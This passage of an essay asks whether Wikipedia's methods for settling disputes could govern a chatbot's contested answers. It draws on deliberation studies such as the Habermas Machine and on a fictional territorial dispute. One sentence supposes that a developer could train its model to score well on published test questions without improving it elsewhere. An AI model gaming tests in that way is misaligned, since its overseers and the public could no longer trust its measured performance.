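The developers began with a crude five-grade scale, in which the middle grade depended on an article's length, and published the model's grades for 100 articles. Editors' objections led to a better scale. Three editors then graded each article in a new set of 100, and they disagreed on 56. One cause seemed to be a rule that every article above the lowest grade needed a source. After a discussion, they applied the rule only from the middle grade up and relaxed what counted as a source. The final model was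 trained on just 160 articles and chose the right grade 80.8% of the time.

Editors could also report odd grades at any time on a page named after a Dutch expression for things that don't belong, "strange ducks". An experienced editor reviewed the reports with them each week and took a summary to the developers. The remedy depended on what had gone wrong:

- If the model broke a good guideline, the developers fixed the model.
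- If the guideline was bad, the editors changed it and the developers updated the model.
- If the model had correctly applied a good guideline, the discussion cleared up the misunderstanding.

This would be useful for sorting complaints about a chatbot, since a reader who dislikes an answer usually can't tell whether the model broke its rules or followed a bad one. But the account comes from the people who ran the project, and an article's grade is easier to check than a paragraph about a war.

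### Writing rules from specific cases

People often agree on a general rule but later find they disagree about what it allows. *PolicyCraft* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested a system that brings out these disagreements early. Over three days, 68 students in two university courses wrote rules for using generative AI in their coursework. About half could propose specific cases, vote on whether to allow each one, and link the cases to draft rules. The software displayed a warning if a rule would forbid something most students wanted to allow. The other students could edit and discuss rules but had no tools for cases.

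In the first course, 14 of the 19 rules written with cases won majority support, compared with 7 of 31 written without them. In the second, the figures were 8 of 11 and 7 of 19. Students who worked with cases also found it easier to understand why others disagreed with them.

Students from outside the courses saw no significant difference in the quality of the rules, and some thought the case-based ones were too detailed. The instructors, who were also among the researchers, had to combine and rewrite them before use. Cases therefore seem to help people agree on rules, but there is little evidence that they produce better ones.

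PolicyCraft also requires anyone who edits a rule to review its linked cases before saving. This would be important for AI models because editors can more easily notice when a fix for one case changes the result in another.

### Statements that a divided group can accept

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, looks for common ground among people who disagree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 people. In a typical session:

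1. Up to five people each write an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a ranked-choice count selects the leading ones.
4. The participants rank these themselves and criticise the winner.
5. The system uses the criticisms to write new drafts, and the participants vote again.

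Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics* reports that participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators in 56% of cases. The process took about 15 minutes for one question. Disagreement fell in the groups that used the AI but not in groups that talked without a mediator. The results were similar in an online assembly that reflected the UK's population.

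*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes several limits of the AI mediation system. It was designed to combine opinions fairly, not to judge whether they were well informed. Participants never spoke to each other. In much larger groups, the system might produce bland statements that nobody could check against thousands of opinions. After the round of criticism, it also gave minority views more weight than their share of the group, which some people would consider an advantage.

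The Habermas Machine ignores the quality of information, which is a serious problem when facts are contested. If all five people believed something false, the machine could write a clear and popular statement of it, while a Wikipedia closer should reject the claim for lack of a source. The machine might therefore be good at drafting options for an RfC, but it should not close one.

Other critics object to its aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) summarises three papers from 2025. Volpe argued that deliberation should not be built around reaching consensus, and that Habermas never claimed it should. Palomo Hernández pointed out that the choice of training data and voting method already favours some ideas of what deliberation is for. Oleart and Palomo Hernández saw the machine as a technical substitute for politics. Zaghouani proposes a still untested design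 in which participants can challenge any clause that misrepresents them, normally up to three times a round, and people must approve the final text.

Having an AI speak for people can also backfire. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment with 96 Koreans in groups of three senior members and one junior. When an AI reworded the junior members' private messages to hide who wrote them, participation rose, but the juniors felt less safe and less satisfied. The seniors tended to discount the messages because they seemed machine-written. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation run with AI, especially if they were sceptical of the technology.

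*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) went further and let AI agents deliberate in their users' absence. Each agent interviewed its user, then wrote opinions and ranked possible group statements. Opinions that agents wrote on their own were more alike than those they wrote after an interview on the topic. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Users could correct their agents at any time, but only 8 of 91 ever revised an opinion, and the right to object does little good if few people read the text.

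### An illustration: which country does Velmar belong to?

Suppose a developer combined these ideas with Wikipedia's methods. Velmar is a fictional territory that Norland governs and Sarovia also claims, and all the numbers in this example are made up.

The developer keeps a public record of its model's answers to several thousand contested questions. Outsiders choose some of the questions so that the developer can't list only easy ones. For the question about Velmar, it runs the model 200 times, using several wordings and both countries' languages, and publishes every answer with the date, the model's version and the rule that applies. The model states that Velmar is part of Norland in 130 of the answers and mentions the dispute in the other 70.

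A reader in Sarovia gets the first kind of answer and challenges it. She agrees to publish the question and answer, but not the rest of her conversation, and cites a reference work on international law showing that most governments recognise neither claim. A volunteer checks the record. Since 65% of answers have the fault, the challenge goes ahead, and the service adds a notice of the dispute to new answers on the subject. If only one answer in 200 had the fault, the volunteer would log it as a stray error.

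The volunteer opens an RfC with a neutral question: "How should the model describe Velmar's status?" Software invites people at random from a pool of volunteers, and 60 take part. Thirty-four want to keep the plain answer, mostly because Norland has governed Velmar for fifty years. Twenty-six want the model to mention both claims. They cite the reference work and two others, and some of them also want the model to call Velmar "occupied".

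Three experienced volunteers with no ties to the company close the discussion. They accept that Norland governs Velmar, but point out that this does not settle whose territory it is. They find a consensus for describing who governs Velmar, who claims it and how widely other governments recognise each claim, but not for using "occupied", because reliable sources disagree about the word.

If the participants had found no consensus, Wikipedia's usual default would keep the earlier wording. Here that would favour the company, which wrote the first rule without asking anyone. A fairer default would attribute each claim to the government that makes it, provided reliable sources treat the dispute as serious.

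Next, the volunteers work out what went wrong, as the Dutch editors did. The model was following a rule to name the country that governs a place, so the rule was at fault. The developer replaces it with one based on the closing statement and adds the Velmar questions to its tests. The model passes if at least 95% of its answers include all three facts and none treats either claim as settled. If the old rule had already required such answers, the developer would only have had to add the tests and fix the model.

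The developer then checks for side effects by rerunning 2,000 other questions. Volunteers read the 90 answers whose substance has changed. Seventy are better, including several about other disputed territories. Another twelve, about Velmar's weather or hotels, now include a paragraph about sovereignty. The remaining eight now describe an ordinary province as disputed because a small local party wants independence. The volunteers narrow the rule to questions about legal status and to disputes that reliable sources consider significant, and the developer runs the test again.

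Norland's supporters appeal. A separate panel checks whether the closers had a conflict of interest, ignored a source or missed an organised campaign, but does not reopen the argument about wording. It upholds the result. A later treaty between the two countries would be new evidence and could justify another RfC.

The company might still refuse to apply the decision. The process could require it to publish its reasons, but the panel could overrule the refusal only if the company had agreed in advance to be bound, as Meta did for its Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts.

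### Why answers are harder to dispute than articles

Even a large public sample would miss many faults. Some answers depend on what a user wrote earlier, or on instructions added by a business that uses the model in its product. Readers can submit such answers, but people who like a slanted answer are unlikely to report it. A company could also train its model to do well on the published questions without improving it elsewhere, so outsiders would need to try new wordings.

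Corrections are also less durable. A developer can change its model's future answers, but not those already sent. Low and colleagues similarly found that when users of their platform corrected what an agent had stored about them, its later contributions changed, but its existing contributions to similar debates did not. A correction to a chatbot may also disappear when the company releases a new model, so the Velmar questions would have to stay in the tests for every later version. An RfC that took six months might end after the model it concerned had been replaced.

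Only the developer can change the model on its own service. Yu and McDonald (2026), in *Computer-Aided Tagging on Wikimedia Commons*, studied a tool that used a Google image-recognition service to suggest labels for pictures on Wikipedia's sister site. Contributors could accept or skip each suggestion, but they could not improve Google's model, because it did not learn from their feedback. The tool had a mixed reception and went out of use in September 2023.

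Elmqvist and colleagues cite Suresh and colleagues, who described a "participatory ceiling" on how much control a community can have over a foundation model and suggested giving communities more say over layers built for particular fields. The public might also realistically control written rules and tests, since people can argue about them without training a model.

Anyone with access to a model can question it, publish the answers and hold an RfC about them without the developer's permission. *Bringing AI participation down to scale* (Moats and Ganguly, 2025) reviews ten projects that OpenAI funded in 2023 to design ways for the public to participate in AI. It encourages other approaches, perhaps from outside the technology industry. An independent project could choose harder questions than a company would, but would have to rely on publicity to get its decisions adopted.

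The process could ban people who lie about sources or run several accounts, but a ban would not discipline a model. Pressure to correct the model would have to be put on its developer, through a contract, the law or bad publicity. If the developer agreed beforehand, volunteers could also require a dispute notice on a subject until the model passed its tests.

Finding trustworthy volunteers would be difficult too, because a new forum would have no edit history to judge them by. The forum would also be a tempting target for manipulation, since one successful campaign could change what a very large audience reads. Some of the Wikibench editors refused payment because they considered the work part of improving Wikipedia. People may be less willing to work for free for an AI company, and if the company pays them, others may doubt their independence.

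### How many disputes people could handle

Editors open roughly a thousand requests for comment (RfCs) a year on the English Wikipedia. If a chatbot had a billion weekly users who each asked only one question a week, it would give 52 billion answers a year. If people disputed just one in a million of those answers, there would be 52,000 disputes a year, about fifty times the number of RfCs.

Editors open a thousand requests for comment, but people could manage more, and a wealthy company could pay for them. Even ten times as many would cover only a fifth of those disputes.

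Quickly checking every answer would also be impractical. The *Wikibench* paper cites an estimate that reviewing 290,000 Wikipedia edits a day without AI would take 483 hours, or about six seconds per edit. At that speed, checking a billion answers a week would take about 1.7 million hours and require about 42,000 full-time reviewers. The same estimate suggests that AI could reduce the reviewing by 90%, which would still require about 4,200 people. Reviewers may be able to spot an insult in six seconds, but they would need longer to judge whether a paragraph about Velmar is fair.

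People could cover far more answers by deciding on kinds of answer instead of individual ones. If one question in 10,000 concerns a disputed territory, a single RfC on the general rule would affect 5.2 million answers a year. A few hundred such rules might cover most of the subjects that people regularly argue about, leaving time to revisit the rules that work badly. But people would examine few individual answers closely, so the tests and the check for side effects would have to be good.

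AI could help more people take part in each dispute. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, note that citizens' assemblies typically have 50 to 200 members, and that even well-funded deliberative polls reach only a few hundred people. They want AI to summarise, translate and moderate discussions while people make the decisions. Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 groups of ten, finding common ground in each, and then combining the groups' statements in stages. Even at 15 minutes each, one question would take 250 hours of people's time. Involving more people could make a decision more representative, but it wouldn't let them settle many more disputes.

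### Which mechanisms would transfer

Some of Wikipedia's mechanisms could govern a model's rules with little change. Others depend on having a shared text that anyone can edit.

| Mechanism | Does it transfer? | How it would work for a model |
|---|---|---|
| Talk pages | As they are | People discuss each rule and published set of answers in public |
| Neutrality and due weight | As they are | Some developers already have similar rules |
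| Source ratings | As they are | A developer adopts Wikipedia's list or opens its own to challenge |
| RfCs and closers | In altered form | People decide on a kind of answer, and the developer carries out the decision |
| Page history | In altered form | Dated samples of answers replace a complete record |
| Reverts | In altered form | A confirmed challenge adds a notice, and a failed test can block a change |
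| Adversarial editing | In altered form | Opponents edit the rules and tests, not the answers themselves |
| Three-revert rule | Not at all | Readers cannot repeatedly override each other's changes to an answer |
| Elected arbitrators | In altered form | They can sanction participants, but need the developer's consent to bind it |
| Bans on the author of disputed text | Not at all | A ban gives a model no reason to behave better |

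A modified version of X's bridging-based ranking could also help by identifying challenges that people from opposing camps consider worth discussing. The ranking should not decide whether a challenge succeeds, because a well-sourced challenge may appeal to only one camp.

If a developer adopted Wikipedia's source ratings, it would also take on the arguments over their political bias. Keeping its own ratings secret would avoid those arguments, but only because outsiders couldn't see the ratings to dispute them.

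Of Wikipedia's dispute procedures, reverting would lose the most if applied to chatbot answers. If every user could revert an answer, one person could change what everyone else receives, so somebody would have to confirm each challenge first. Until then, the disputed answer would stay in use, and the person objecting would have to argue first, whereas on Wikipedia that burden falls on whoever wants the text restored.
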